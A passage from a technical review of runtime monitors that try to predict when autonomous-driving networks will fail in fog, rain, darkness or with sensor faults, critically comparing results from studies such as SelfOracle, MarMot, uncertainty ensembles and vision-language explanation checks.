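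Schmidt and colleagues found that averaging the pixel uncertainties a network already produces over the whole image does not work as a fog alarm. On Foggy Cityscapes, this average had an AUROC of only 0.50 for U3HS and 0.66 for P2F. On the real bad-weather images of ACDC, the values were 0.30 for U3HS and 0.45 for P2F, which means that both networks tended to be more certain there than on clear Cityscapes images. Their explanation is that the uncertainty outputs suit small unknown objects and that averaging discards the pattern of uncertainty across the image.

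### Unknown objects at night and in rain or snow

Most of the standard test sets contain only clear weather, but some tests have combined unknown objects with bad weather. The first version of *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) pasted objects into both foggy and clear Cityscapes images, and *ATTA* (2023) added random smog, colour shifts and blur to a later version of the benchmark.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, collected 468 photographs from the internet for a test set called ComsAmy. The photographs show 48 kinds of anomaly, such as animals and unusual vehicles. Of these photographs, 250 were taken in clear weather and 218 in rain, fog, frost, blizzards, sandstorms or darkness. An object counts as an anomaly only if it is outside the Cityscapes classes, could get in the car's way and is big or heavy enough to matter in a collision.

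| Detector | AP, clear | AP, adverse | FPR95, clear | FPR95, adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.9% | 19.3% | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| PEBAL | 40.4% | 21.3% | 55.4% | 84.2% |
| RPL | 65.4% | 49.7% | 43.6% | 61.4% |

PEBAL and RPL both learn from street images with pasted objects. PEBAL retrains the segmentation network, while RPL leaves it unchanged and trains a small added module. PEBAL clearly outperforms softmax confidence in clear weather but loses almost all of that advantage in bad weather. RPL still outperforms softmax confidence in bad weather, although it flags 61% of normal pixels when set to catch 95% of anomalous ones.

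Xia and colleagues then averaged RPL's results with those of another detector, Mask2Anomaly, for each condition. The two still did fairly well at night and in frost and fog, but much worse in rain, blizzards and sandstorms. The 218 adverse photographs average about 36 for each of the six conditions, so a few difficult pictures could change this ranking. The clear and adverse photographs also show different places and objects, so some of the gap in results may not be due to weather.

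Generated images allow closer control over the scene. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ClimaOoD*, used an image generator to create street scenes in several kinds of weather and to insert objects such as dogs and sofas. They tested four detectors in clear and adverse weather across six kinds of scene. In all 24 comparisons, the detector did slightly worse in adverse weather, with AP falling by 0.7 to 2 percentage points and FPR95 rising by 0.4 to 2. The paper's introduction gives a larger rise in average FPR95, from 7.8% to 11.0%, which does not match its results table.

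The losses may be small because of how the team chose its images. It selected 1,200 test images by hand, giving priority to those with clear annotations. It would probably have rejected an image in which the generator had almost hidden a dog in snow, although a detector would be most useful in such cases.

*Generalize or Detect?* (2024) used a third approach, with generated objects in real ACDC scenes of fog, rain, snow and night. RPL appears in all three tests:

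| Test set | Weather | Objects | RPL's FPR95, clear | RPL's FPR95, adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComsAmy | Real | Real | 43.6% | 61.4% |
| *ClimaOoD*, city streets | Generated | Generated | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| ACDC with generated objects | Real | Generated | – | 1.2% |

RPL finds generated objects in real bad weather with very few false alarms, so weather alone cannot explain its 61% on ComsAmy. Its high FPR95 on the clear ComsAmy photographs suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the scenes, which include deserts, forests and polar regions very different from a German city.

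Generated objects might also be easier to find because the generator leaves traces around them. One result in *Generalize or Detect?* counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which detectors recognise the traces and so should improve after training on objects generated by the same method. Mask2Anomaly did little or no better after such training, with an AP of 74.5% or 72.0% depending on the version, compared with 73.8% after training on pasted photographs. Training on scenes that varied both the objects and the weather raised its AP to 86.2%.

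The same experiments show that making a network more tolerant of weather can make unknown objects harder to find. Training a DeepLabV3+ network on images with randomly altered colour, contrast and sharpness raised its mean IoU for known classes in bad weather from 46.9% to 48.6%, but it also raised the FPR95 for unknown objects from 55.5% to 72.8%. The network may have learned to ignore differences that help reveal unknown objects. In contrast, Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection but lowered accuracy on corrupted images.

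A better test would place real objects in real weather and record both with the same equipment. *DriveOSS* (2026) does this with a camera and a laser scanner, recording unknown obstacles in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy conditions and at night. STU, an earlier laser-scanner dataset of real obstacles, contains only clear daytime scenes.

### White blocks and sensor noise

Faults in the camera are covariate shifts too. Schmidt and colleagues simulated two such faults on Cityscapes to test whether their mixture-based fog alarm would respond. The first was a white block covering part of the image, in 20 sizes from 0.7% to 11.9% of the image area. The second was Gaussian noise at 50 strengths, with standard deviations from 0.001 to 0.01.

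They then measured how closely detection followed the size of the fault, using the Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the values, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only their order.

| Fault | Pearson, with AUROC | Spearman, with AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| White block | 0.91 | 0.997 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.71 | 0.991 |

The Spearman values are almost 1, so nearly every increase in the fault's severity made it easier to detect. The lower Pearson value for noise means detection improved unevenly, perhaps quickly at first and more slowly later.

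The correlations do not measure how many faults the alarm catches. An AUROC that rose from 0.51 to 0.56 in 50 even steps would have a Spearman correlation of 1, but the alarm would still be close to guessing. For the blocks, the team left out of the calculation both the larger ones, which the alarm separated perfectly from normal images, and the smaller ones, which it did not reliably detect. The steady improvement therefore applies only to the sizes in between.

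Even the smallest block in that range is thousands of times larger than a single dead pixel. It covers 0.7% of the image, which on a full Cityscapes image is about 14,700 pixels, or a square 121 pixels on each side.

The averaging formula explains much of this result. If a block covers a share a of the image, changes the features there by Δ and has little effect on the features elsewhere, the average Z′ changes by about aΔ. The largest block therefore changes the average 17 times as much as the smallest, and a single dead pixel hardly changes it. This kind of alarm suits faults that affect much of the picture, such as a large failed area of the sensor.

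### Single damaged pixels

Small faults matter more than the block test suggests. *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (Huber, 2024) tested current detectors under sensor degradation, lens contamination, bad weather and motion blur, and found weaknesses in every detector. Changing a single pixel, as can happen when a sensor ages, sometimes changed performance notably. The abstract does not give the size of these changes or name the detectors.

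This doesn't contradict the block experiment. Schmidt and colleagues measured whether a detector can recognise a fault, while Huber studied how well detectors hold up when a fault is present. A fault too small for a detector to recognise can still interfere with its detection of other things. The two studies may also have used different kinds of score. Averaging a score over the image dilutes the effect of a damaged pixel, but a score that depends on the largest value in a feature map could change a lot because of that pixel.

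An invented example shows how both findings can hold for the same detector. The hypothetical detector from the earlier light-fog example has a threshold of 1.645, which flags 5% of normal frames. Suppose frames with debris have a mean score of 2 and the same spread as normal frames, so the detector catches 64% of them, and a dead pixel then lowers every score by 0.3.

The detector now catches only 52% of frames with debris. It cannot warn of the fault, because it scores damaged frames as more normal than intact ones. If the pixel had instead raised every score by 0.3, false alarms would have risen from 5% to 8.9% of normal frames. The detector would still have detected the fault poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.58 between damaged and intact frames.

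Unlike fog and debris, a dead pixel stays in the same place in every frame. A separate check could look for pixels whose values never change as the car moves, without using an out-of-distribution detector. Dirt on the lens also stays in place for a while, but the same check could miss it because dirt can be partly transparent, so the scene behind it keeps changing the pixel values.

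## Simulated driving with injected rain, fog, snow and darkness

In a driving simulator, the network's outputs control the car, so researchers can compare an alarm with whether the car then crashed, left the road or drove on safely. They can't do this with photographs. The network can correct a slight steering error in the next frame, but if the error persists, it can take the car off the road even though no single frame looks bad.

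A frame often has no agreed correct steering angle. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, which introduced SelfOracle, notes that the right angle in a sharp bend depends on the car's speed. The paper therefore counts only collisions and departures from the road as failures.

### How the SelfOracle team injected the weather

The team trained three driving networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, to copy a human driver on three tracks in the Udacity simulator. All training used the simulator's default sunny weather. The team then added rain, fog and snow as moving particles. Rain ranged from 100 to 10,000 particles per second, fog from 100 to 2,000 and snow from 100 to 800. The daylight and each weather effect cycled between their weakest and strongest levels every 60 seconds.

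Each of the three networks drove two laps of each of the three tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. One condition was clear weather, four had a single change (rain, fog, snow or a day-night cycle), and three combined the day-night cycle with rain, fog or snow.

### Fitting a threshold to clear weather

SelfOracle's score is the autoencoder's mean squared pixel error. The team assumed that the error of each pixel is roughly normal, with a variance of its own, so that the average of the squared errors roughly follows a gamma distribution:

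f(e) = β^α · e^(α−1) · exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

Here α sets the shape of the curve, β sets its scale, and Γ is the gamma function. The team fitted both parameters to the errors from clear weather. An engineer then chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and places the threshold θ so that a share ε of the fitted curve lies above it:

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F is the cumulative distribution. In the paper's example, α is 15 and β is 392, so the average error is 15/392 ≈ 0.038. The threshold works out at 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%.

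With a fitted curve, an engineer can set a very low false-alarm rate, such as one in 10,000, without collecting enough clear frames to count such rare events. In this experiment, though, settings below 1% were useless because the monitors caught almost no failures.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how a monitor combines successive frames. In *LSRE* (2025), a monitor for hazardous situations raised false alarms on 8.29% of frames during 30 minutes of normal driving in CARLA, another simulator. A filter that took earlier frames into account cut this to 0.98%.

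### Which alarms count as correct

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act, so the SelfOracle team ignored alarms in the last 50 frames before a failure, a little over four seconds. It credited the monitor with a catch only if the alarm came in the 30 frames before that. For a car that leaves the road at frame 1,000, the labels are:

| Frames | Label | How an alarm counts |
|---|---|---|
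| 890–919 | Normal window | False alarm |
| 920–949 | Anomalous window | Correct |
| 950–999 | Reaction period | Ignored |
| 1,001–1,060 | Recovery after the failure | Ignored |

Earlier frames form additional normal windows of 30 frames each. An alarm at frame 915 therefore counts as false, even though the car leaves the road about eight seconds later. Some of the false alarms below may have been early warnings.

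The team computed all of this afterwards from recorded images. The alarms did not slow or stop the car, so the experiment tested whether they came before failures but not whether they would have prevented any.

### What the variational autoencoder caught

The version with the most catches used a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a probability distribution instead of a single code. Its totals over all three driving networks were:

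| Threshold set for | Failures caught, of 526 | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms | 405 (77%) | 1,027 (11.9% of normal windows) | 4.6% |
| 1% false alarms | 294 (56%) | 619 (5.2%) | 0.2% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in clear weather, but its results table gives 4.6% for that setting.

The gamma curve predicted the 5% false alarm rate well in clear weather, but the rate more than doubled in altered conditions. At the 5% setting, 1,027 of the 1,432 alarms in altered conditions preceded no failure under the team's labels. Each window lasts about three seconds, so the monitor would raise a false alarm roughly once a minute in clear weather and once every 25 seconds in altered conditions. At the 1% setting, it would raise one about every 25 minutes in clear weather and every minute in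 altered conditions. An operator could probably tolerate the 1% setting in clear weather, but the monitor would miss over a fifth of the failures it could otherwise catch.

The number of alarms the monitor raised also depended little on which network was driving. It raised 453 for DAVE-2, 489 for Epoch and 490 for Chauffeur, although Chauffeur failed only 121 times and the others failed 196 and 209 times. About a third of the alarms were correct for DAVE-2 and Epoch, but only a fifth for Chauffeur. As with Guérin's brightened photographs, more of the alarms are false when the network is better.

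Crediting alarms from an earlier window, up to six seconds before the failure, barely reduced the monitor's performance. The team warns against reading too much into this, because the injected weather changed smoothly and nearly all the images contained a good deal of it. The autoencoder was probably detecting bad weather in general more than the start of a particular mistake.

In one illustrated drive, the error rose in light rain, when the car drifted from the centre of the road, but crossed the threshold only in heavy rain at night, when the car left the road. The paper reports totals for each driving network and pools the weather conditions, so they do not show how many of the 121 missed failures came from each condition.

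### Similar AUROCs, very different catches

The team tested four other versions of SelfOracle and rebuilt an earlier method, DeepRoad, which uses a pre-trained image classifier to reduce each image to three numbers and then measures its distance from the training images. The table shows all six at the 5% setting.

| Version | AUROC | Failures caught | False alarms, altered | False alarms, clear |
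|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 10% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 56% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 4% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The LSTM, a network with a memory, predicts the current frame from the preceding ones and uses the prediction error as its score. It ranked the windows almost as well as the variational autoencoder, with an AUROC only 0.009 lower. But its threshold was too high, so it caught only 10% of failures, compared with the autoencoder's 77%. DeepRoad ranked the windows worst but still caught three times as many failures as the LSTM.

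An engineer could have noticed the LSTM's problem without seeing a crash. Its threshold was set for 5% false alarms but produced none in clear weather, so it was too high. A few more laps in clear weather would show how far to lower it.

The convolutional autoencoder has a different problem, in that altered conditions seem to have made it less likely to raise an alarm. It raised alarms in 2.2% of clear-weather windows but in only 0.5% of the normal windows in altered conditions. Fog and darkness remove detail, and an image with less detail may be easier to reconstruct. Nalisnick's density models had a similar weakness with simple images.

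### MarMot: checking the network against a mirror image

SelfOracle uses only the camera image, so it cannot distinguish a driving network that copes with rain from one that does not. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) proposes a monitor, MarMot, that tests the driving network directly. MarMot alters each camera image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering, runs the network again on the altered image and compares the two outputs.

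The team tried five alterations. Darkening the image, raising its contrast, adding noise or blurring it slightly should leave the steering unchanged, while mirroring the image should reverse it. If the network steers by s on the original and s′ on the mirror image, the score is

u = |s + s′|

If the network steers by 0.20 in clear weather and by −0.19 on the mirror image, the score is 0.01. If fog changes the second value to 0.05, the score rises to 0.25. However, the check may miss some failures. A network that receives an all-white image and steers straight ahead on both versions gets a perfect score of 0, even though the car will leave the road at the next bend.

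Ayerdi and colleagues found that some monitors' scores did not fit any standard distribution. So instead of using the gamma curve, they took the highest score in a set of clear-weather recordings and multiplied it by 1.1.

The simulated test used 31 Udacity recordings of DAVE-2 driving. Thirty covered rain, fog and snow at ten strengths each, and the last had a day-night cycle. The recordings contained 65 usable departures from the road. SelfOracle's variational autoencoder detected all of them, while the mirror check detected 54% and the darkening and noise checks detected 34% each.

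The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because Ayerdi and colleagues counted an alarm at any time in the stretch of driving before a departure, whereas the original experiment required it within a particular three-second window. The weather was also present from the start of each recording, so a monitor that only recognised bad weather had plenty of time to raise an alarm that would count as a success. The team trained the autoencoder ten times with different random seeds. On average it raised a false alarm in 17% of the ten clear-weather stretches, and the number of false alarms ranged from none to four.

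The same autoencoder caught 79% of the failures when a faulty network drove in clear weather, although it has no access to the network. Presumably the view becomes unusual once the car drifts towards the edge of the road. This drift may also have helped the autoencoder catch some of the failures in bad weather.

### A small rover and harmless disturbances

Ayerdi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real vehicle, a small wheeled rover that followed coloured tape on a laboratory floor at up to 0.4 metres per second. They applied 13 of Hendrycks's image corruptions, including fog and brightness, to the live camera feed. On each of two circuits, they recorded 52 drives that ended with the rover leaving the track.

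They then weakened the corruptions until the rover could complete its laps and recorded another 26 drives per circuit. Every alarm on these drives is false. Few experiments measure false alarms this directly, because most compare harmful weather only with perfect weather. The table gives the results for the two circuits in order.

| Monitor | Udacity weather, failures caught | Rover, failures caught | Rover, harmless drives with an alarm |
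|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror check | 54% | 35%, 65% | 50%, 8% |
| Darkening check | 34% | 15%, 33% | 23%, 0% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 26% | 31%, 37% | 0%, 0% |
| SelfOracle, variational | 100% | 9%, 10% | 0%, 0% |
| SelfOracle, convolutional | 18% | 17%, 27% | 8%, 6% |

On the first circuit, the mirror check raised an alarm more often on harmless drives (half) than on harmful ones (about a third). The harmless drives may have given the monitor more time to raise an alarm, since they lasted about 20 seconds, while the strong corruptions took the rover off the track within about seven. On the second circuit, the check worked well, with alarms on about 34 of the 52 harmful drives and 2 of the 26 harmless ones.

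The variational autoencoder was the best monitor in the simulator but one of the worst on the rover. A lower threshold would probably not have helped, because its AUROC for separating harmful from clear drives fell from 0.90 in the simulator to 0.26 and 0.52 on the rover's two circuits. Longer clear laps on the first circuit may partly explain the 0.26, since they gave the score more chances to peak.

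Ayerdi and colleagues thought the simulator's disturbances looked subtler than the rover's, which makes the reversal more surprising. They suggest that the difference between simulated and real pictures could matter, as could the timing, because the rover's corruptions began abruptly mid-drive.

The team also disturbed the rover's surroundings by darkening the room, shining a torch, covering the tape and placing obstacles. The mirror check caught 44% of the resulting failures on one circuit and 56% on the other, while the variational autoencoder caught 10% on both. These percentages are very rough because each circuit had only nine failed drives.

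The rover results show that a monitor's success in one simulator is weak evidence that it will succeed on a real camera. They pool all 13 corruptions, so they do not isolate any monitor's performance in fog.

### Disagreement between driving networks

The ensemble in that table comes from a family of methods that estimate a network's uncertainty. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested two of them on weather in the Udacity simulator. A deep ensemble contains N copies of the driving network, each trained from different random starting weights. If copy n steers by sₙ and the average is s̄, the uncertainty is the spread

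u = √[(1/N) Σ (sₙ − s̄)²]

The copies' outputs should agree on images like those in training and differ on unfamiliar ones. MC-Dropout gets a similar spread from a single network by running it repeatedly, here at least 32 times, with a random 5% of its units switched off each time.

Grewal and colleagues used 30 simulations with moderate rain, fog or snow and 21 with extreme weather, some of them at night. They fitted a gamma curve to clear-weather scores, as the SelfOracle team had done, and checked for an alarm one, two and three seconds before each failure. The table shows the average of these three results.

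| Monitor | Moderate, caught | Moderate, precision | Extreme, caught | Extreme, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 89% | 91% | 100% | 42% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 92% | 96% | 100% | 42% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 90% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| MC-Dropout, 32 passes | 83% | 26% | 96% | 22% |
| SelfOracle | 84% | 44% | 95% | 72% |

Ensembles clearly do best in moderate weather. In extreme weather, the smaller ensembles catch every failure but with much lower precision than SelfOracle, and only the ensemble of 50 avoids false alarms. The paper recommends small ensembles partly for their speed. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle and 17.7 for the ensemble of 50.

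The averages don't show how much detection drops in moderate weather when the warning must come earlier, which matters for safety. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in which three seconds' warning was enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour, the speed of the car here. In moderate weather, the ensemble of ten caught all failures one second ahead but only 79% three seconds ahead, while SelfOracle went from 98% to 62%. In extreme weather, SelfOracle still caught 89% three seconds ahead. Moderate weather is therefore harder than extreme weather for SelfOracle, an autoencoder, much as light fog was harder than dense fog for Keser's detectors, even though the weather did cause failures here.

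The precision figures need caution because the paper describes them in two incompatible ways. According to the method section, false alarms are counted on clear-weather drives, but the results section says precision refers to abnormal conditions. If the first description is right, a precision of 100% means that the ensemble raised no false alarms in clear weather, and the figure doesn't measure how often it raises them in harmless rain. The results are also somewhat optimistic because each monitor is reported at the best of five thresholds.

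The MarMot experiment by Ayerdi and colleagues and a study by Grewal and colleagues both tested an ensemble of ten networks, using moderate rain, fog and snow recordings from the same earlier study. Ayerdi's group found that the ensemble caught 26% of failures, while Grewal's found 92%. The threshold probably explains much of the gap. Ayerdi's group set it 10% above the highest score seen in clear weather, so a single odd clear frame could raise it for the whole test. Grewal's group fitted a gamma curve to all the scores, which is less sensitive to one extreme value. The two groups also trained their networks separately and combined frames differently, so the threshold may not account for the whole gap.

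Grewal's monitors, like SelfOracle, scored existing recordings. The group had to train new networks whose uncertainty it could measure, so the ensemble apparently did not include the networks that had driven the car. The ensemble's disagreement predicted another network's failures, which is useful but does not quite test a car that monitors itself.

### Rain and fog in CARLA

CARLA is an open-source simulator with towns, traffic and adjustable weather. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) used it to test an emergency braking system. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car about 100 metres ahead, and a controller braked accordingly. CARLA's rain setting runs from 0 to 100, and the network trained on values up to 20. In some of the 200 test runs, the rain rose past 20 during the approach.

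One of the two detectors in the experiment rebuilds each frame N times with a variational autoencoder. For each rebuilt image, it computes a value pₖ, the share of held-out normal images with an error at least as large. Normal frames give values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and strange frames give values near 0. The detector combines them into

M = ∫₀¹ Πₖ ε · pₖ^(ε−1) dε

which is large only if many of the values are small. Ten values of 0.5 give an M of about 0.2, while ten values of 0.01 give about 180 million. The detector then adds up the logarithm of M over successive frames, subtracts a constant at each step, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In one clear run, a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder rebuilt poorly raised the score for a moment without setting off an alarm.

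The other detector measures how far an image's features lie from a central point and combines the values over a sliding window. Depending on the settings, the two detectors raised 0 to 2 false alarms in the 108 runs within the training range and caught all 92 runs beyond it. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames, or about 0.6 to 1 second. A car at the test's starting speed of 90 to 100 kilometres per hour covers roughly 16 to 28 metres in that time.

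These results are excellent, but the labels are based on the rain setting rather than the outcome. In one run, the rain raised the distance error to almost 11 metres and the car hit the one in front. The paper does not report how many of the other 91 rainy runs would have ended in a collision, because each run stopped at the alarm. The scene also hardly varied, which probably made any change in the rain easier to detect.

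A second experiment in the same paper shows that runs with such labels do not always end in a crash. In 105 runs, the researchers painted lines on the simulated road to try to mislead a driving network. The detectors flagged every run, but the attack succeeded and the car crashed in only 69. The paper leaves it to later research to distinguish these 69 runs from the others using images alone.

Even in 2025 and 2026, few studies seem to have repeated the SelfOracle experiment directly in CARLA, controlling the weather and recording crashes. Recent work on failure prediction has moved towards other signals. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor on recorded failures to detect danger from a driving network's internal features. Their CARLA routes include several kinds of weather, but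 they did not separate the results by weather.

In another case, AUROC was a poor guide to how many failures a monitor would catch. On one driving network, the paper's new monitor reached an AUROC of 0.833, against 0.715 for a simpler one that checks whether successive driving plans agree. With both thresholds set to flag at most 5% of safe frames, the new monitor warned of 49.7% of failures and the simpler one of 50.5%. The new monitor's warnings came an average of 0.07 seconds earlier.

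On recorded real drives, a signal other than unfamiliarity also predicted errors better. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tried to predict when a network would draw an inaccurate map of the lanes around the car. Scores based on how unusual the network's internal features were had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73. A monitor that used only the finished map reached 0.825, perhaps because inaccurate maps often have visible faults such as jagged or duplicated lanes.

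CARLA could still provide a demanding weather test. In *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026), a driving network that relied on an ordinary camera succeeded in only 48% to 55% of its drives in heavy fog or night-time glare. A detector that recognised those conditions perfectly would flag every drive, and about half of its alarms would be false because the drive succeeded. Adding a module that supplies thermal-style information to the same network, without retraining it, raised the success rate to between 92% and 97%, which would make nearly all of the detector's alarms false.

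## Monitors built on vision-language models

Some recent driving networks produce a short written explanation along with a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. They are built on vision-language models, which take in images and text and generate text. A monitor can check the explanation for signs of trouble or pass the network's internal features to a small classifier that predicts a collision. Both methods assess the planned driving, whereas older detectors respond to how unusual the image looks.

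*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes one such network. It receives several camera views and the car's recent motion. It first writes an explanation that links something in the scene to a manoeuvre, such as slowing down because the car ahead is braking. It then uses both the images and the explanation to generate a trajectory of 64 waypoints, one every tenth of a second, each with a position and a heading. NVIDIA lists safety checks during driving among the possible benefits of the explanation.

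### A changed explanation as an alarm

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested whether corrupted images that change a driving model's explanation also change its trajectory. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, using the original images and eight altered versions. Four versions had Gaussian noise of increasing strength, one was darkened to 40% of its original brightness, one was brightened to 160%, one had light fog (visibility of about 500 metres), and one had heavy fog (about 100 metres).

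The alarm goes off if the explanation for the altered images differs from the original by even one word. In 98.9% of the changed explanations, the action or object was different, so this strict rule rarely flagged mere rewording. In one case, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" became "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention".

The trajectory moved by 4.1 metres on average when the explanation stayed the same and by 21.8 metres when it changed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj count any movement of more than 5 metres as unsafe. In the table, recall is the share of unsafe movements that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of smaller movements that did. The last column is calculated from the others.

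| Condition | Trajectories that moved over 5 m | Recall | False-positive rate | Misses per 1,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, strength 10 | 18.8% | 78.7% | 0.041 | 40 |
| Noise, strength 30 | 48.5% | 60.1% | 0.113 | 194 |
| Noise, strength 50 | 61.0% | 62.4% | 0.189 | 229 |
| Noise, strength 70 | 70.6% | 63.3% | 0.271 | 259 |
| Darkened | 51.7% | 63.5% | 0.128 | 189 |
| Brightened | 34.7% | 72.8% | 0.102 | 94 |
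| Light fog | 18.1% | 76.5% | 0.037 | 43 |
| Heavy fog | 47.3% | 60.0% | 0.102 | 189 |

Under the strongest noise, recall falls to 63.3% and the false-positive rate rises to 0.271. Most of the drop in recall happens earlier, between strengths 10 and 30, while the false-positive rate keeps climbing. Recall is lowest of all in heavy fog.

The paper stresses that the monitor's precision stays at 79% or more in every condition, but this hides much of the decline. In light fog, 18% of trajectories moved by more than 5 metres, so random alarms would have a precision of 18%, compared with 82% for the monitor. Under the strongest noise, random alarms would have a precision of 71%, compared with 85% for the monitor.

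### How much is a 5-metre movement?

Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe 5 metres as enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed. The actual shift seems to be smaller, because their formula combines the shifts of all 64 waypoints into one length. If every waypoint moves by the same distance d, the result is √64 · d = 8d, so shifting the whole path by about 0.6 metres gives a value of 5 metres. The reported values fit this reading. The movement averages about 10 metres over all trials, but each trajectory lies only about 2 metres from the path the car took, so matching waypoints can't be more than about 4 metres apart on average.

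A trajectory that shifts is not necessarily worse. Darkening the images pushed 52% of trajectories past the limit, but their average distance from the recorded path grew by only 0.05 metres, which could be chance. Even the strongest noise added only 0.30 metres. A car that sensibly slowed down in fog would also count as unsafe if its planned trajectory shifted far enough. Applying Guérin's error-based rule would require knowing which of these trajectories led to trouble, and recorded scenes can't show that.

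### Fluent text without visual evidence

Priyadershi and Frtunikj hypothesize that the alarm weakens under severe noise because the part of the network that writes text can fall back on phrases that were common in its training, so the text stays fluent when the images contain little usable information. The part that computes the trajectory, they suggest, has no such fallback and goes wrong. This would explain misses, in which the trajectory changes and the text does not. It explains the rising false-positive rate less well, because in a false positive the text changes and the trajectory hardly does.

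Earlier experiments make the hypothesis plausible. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on completely black images, with questions about how nearby vehicles and pedestrians were moving. GPT-4o chose the right answer 59.5% of the time, compared with 59.0% for clean images. Other models were much less accurate on the black images than on clean ones, and all the models tested are now old. When the question mentioned the damage to the image, several models responded that they couldn't judge the scene, but they rarely mentioned the damage unprompted. Alpamayo-R1 likewise stated that a lane was clear in much the same words whether the images were clean or damaged.

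An alarm based on a network's text also depends on how closely the trajectory follows that text. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the explanations of three driving networks in the CARLA simulator without changing the images. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made Alpamayo 1.5 travel 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. The earlier Alpamayo-R1 responded only a third to a fifth as strongly, so its trajectory may not match its text. CARLA's images differ from Alpamayo's training images, so both networks may rely less on the text on real roads.

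The third network, ORION, responded to text but not to its meaning. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened its planned movement in 90% of steps. The reduction was almost twice as large as that from a real explanation that had accompanied braking. ORION's explanations would mislead a monitor that treated them as reasons for its driving.

### Checking the explanation without a clean copy

The alarm in *Lost in Fog* cannot run in a car, because it needs a clean copy of every damaged image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and propose two substitutes, which they have not yet tested. One compares the explanations for successive frames and looks for sudden changes with no cause in the scene. The other trains a small classifier to predict a large movement from the explanation alone. Comparing successive frames might detect when a car enters a fog bank, but in steady fog the explanations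 could agree while all omitting the same pedestrian.

Another approach is to check the trajectory against the explanation that came with it. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) presents such a monitor for Alpamayo 1.5. It gives the explanation and the trajectory to a separate model, usually a language model. The trajectory is measured relative to the centre of the lane, because otherwise a car following a bend can look as if it were changing lanes. The model rates the match from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 sets off the alarm.

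Of 100 trajectories with sound explanations, 9 were unsafe. With each of four rating models, the monitor flagged 7 of the 9, and it raised false alarms on 18 to 38 of the 91 safe trajectories. One version of SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor from the earlier simulator studies, flagged 3 of the unsafe trajectories, and another version flagged none. For detecting mismatches with one of the rating models, requiring two alarms in a row raised precision from 58% to 88% but lowered recall from 88% to 60%.

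These results exclude the explanations most likely to matter in fog. Yu and colleagues began with 150 pairs and manually removed 50 with unreliable explanations, 43 of them because the explanation relied on something the images did not support. The removed pairs included 8 of the 17 unsafe trajectories. Nobody would do this sorting in a car on the road. If fog hides a pedestrian, the network may report that the road is clear and plan to drive on, and the check will find that the explanation and the plan match. Training that ties the trajectory more closely to the text could make such matching errors more common. The study did not separate its results by weather.

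### Calibrating an alarm on internal features

The internal features may contain information about danger that the model's answer leaves out. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, draw the planned trajectory on the front camera image and ask a vision-language model whether it is safe. They ignore the answer and take the features e(x) that the model computes just before giving it. A simple classifier turns these into an estimated probability of a collision:

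p(x) = σ(w · e(x) + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to limit the rate of misses. Each frame gets the score 1 − p(x), which is low if the frame looks dangerous. Suppose an engineer has 99 frames that led to collisions and wants to catch 90% of such frames. The engineer sets the threshold at the 90th smallest of the 99 scores, and any score at or below it sets off the alarm. If a new collision frame comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked, so it has a 90% chance of setting off the alarm. This holds even if the classifier is poor, but catching 90% with a poor classifier will mean many false alarms.

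Marques and colleagues also let the threshold vary with the scene:

q(x) = q_local(x) + q_corr

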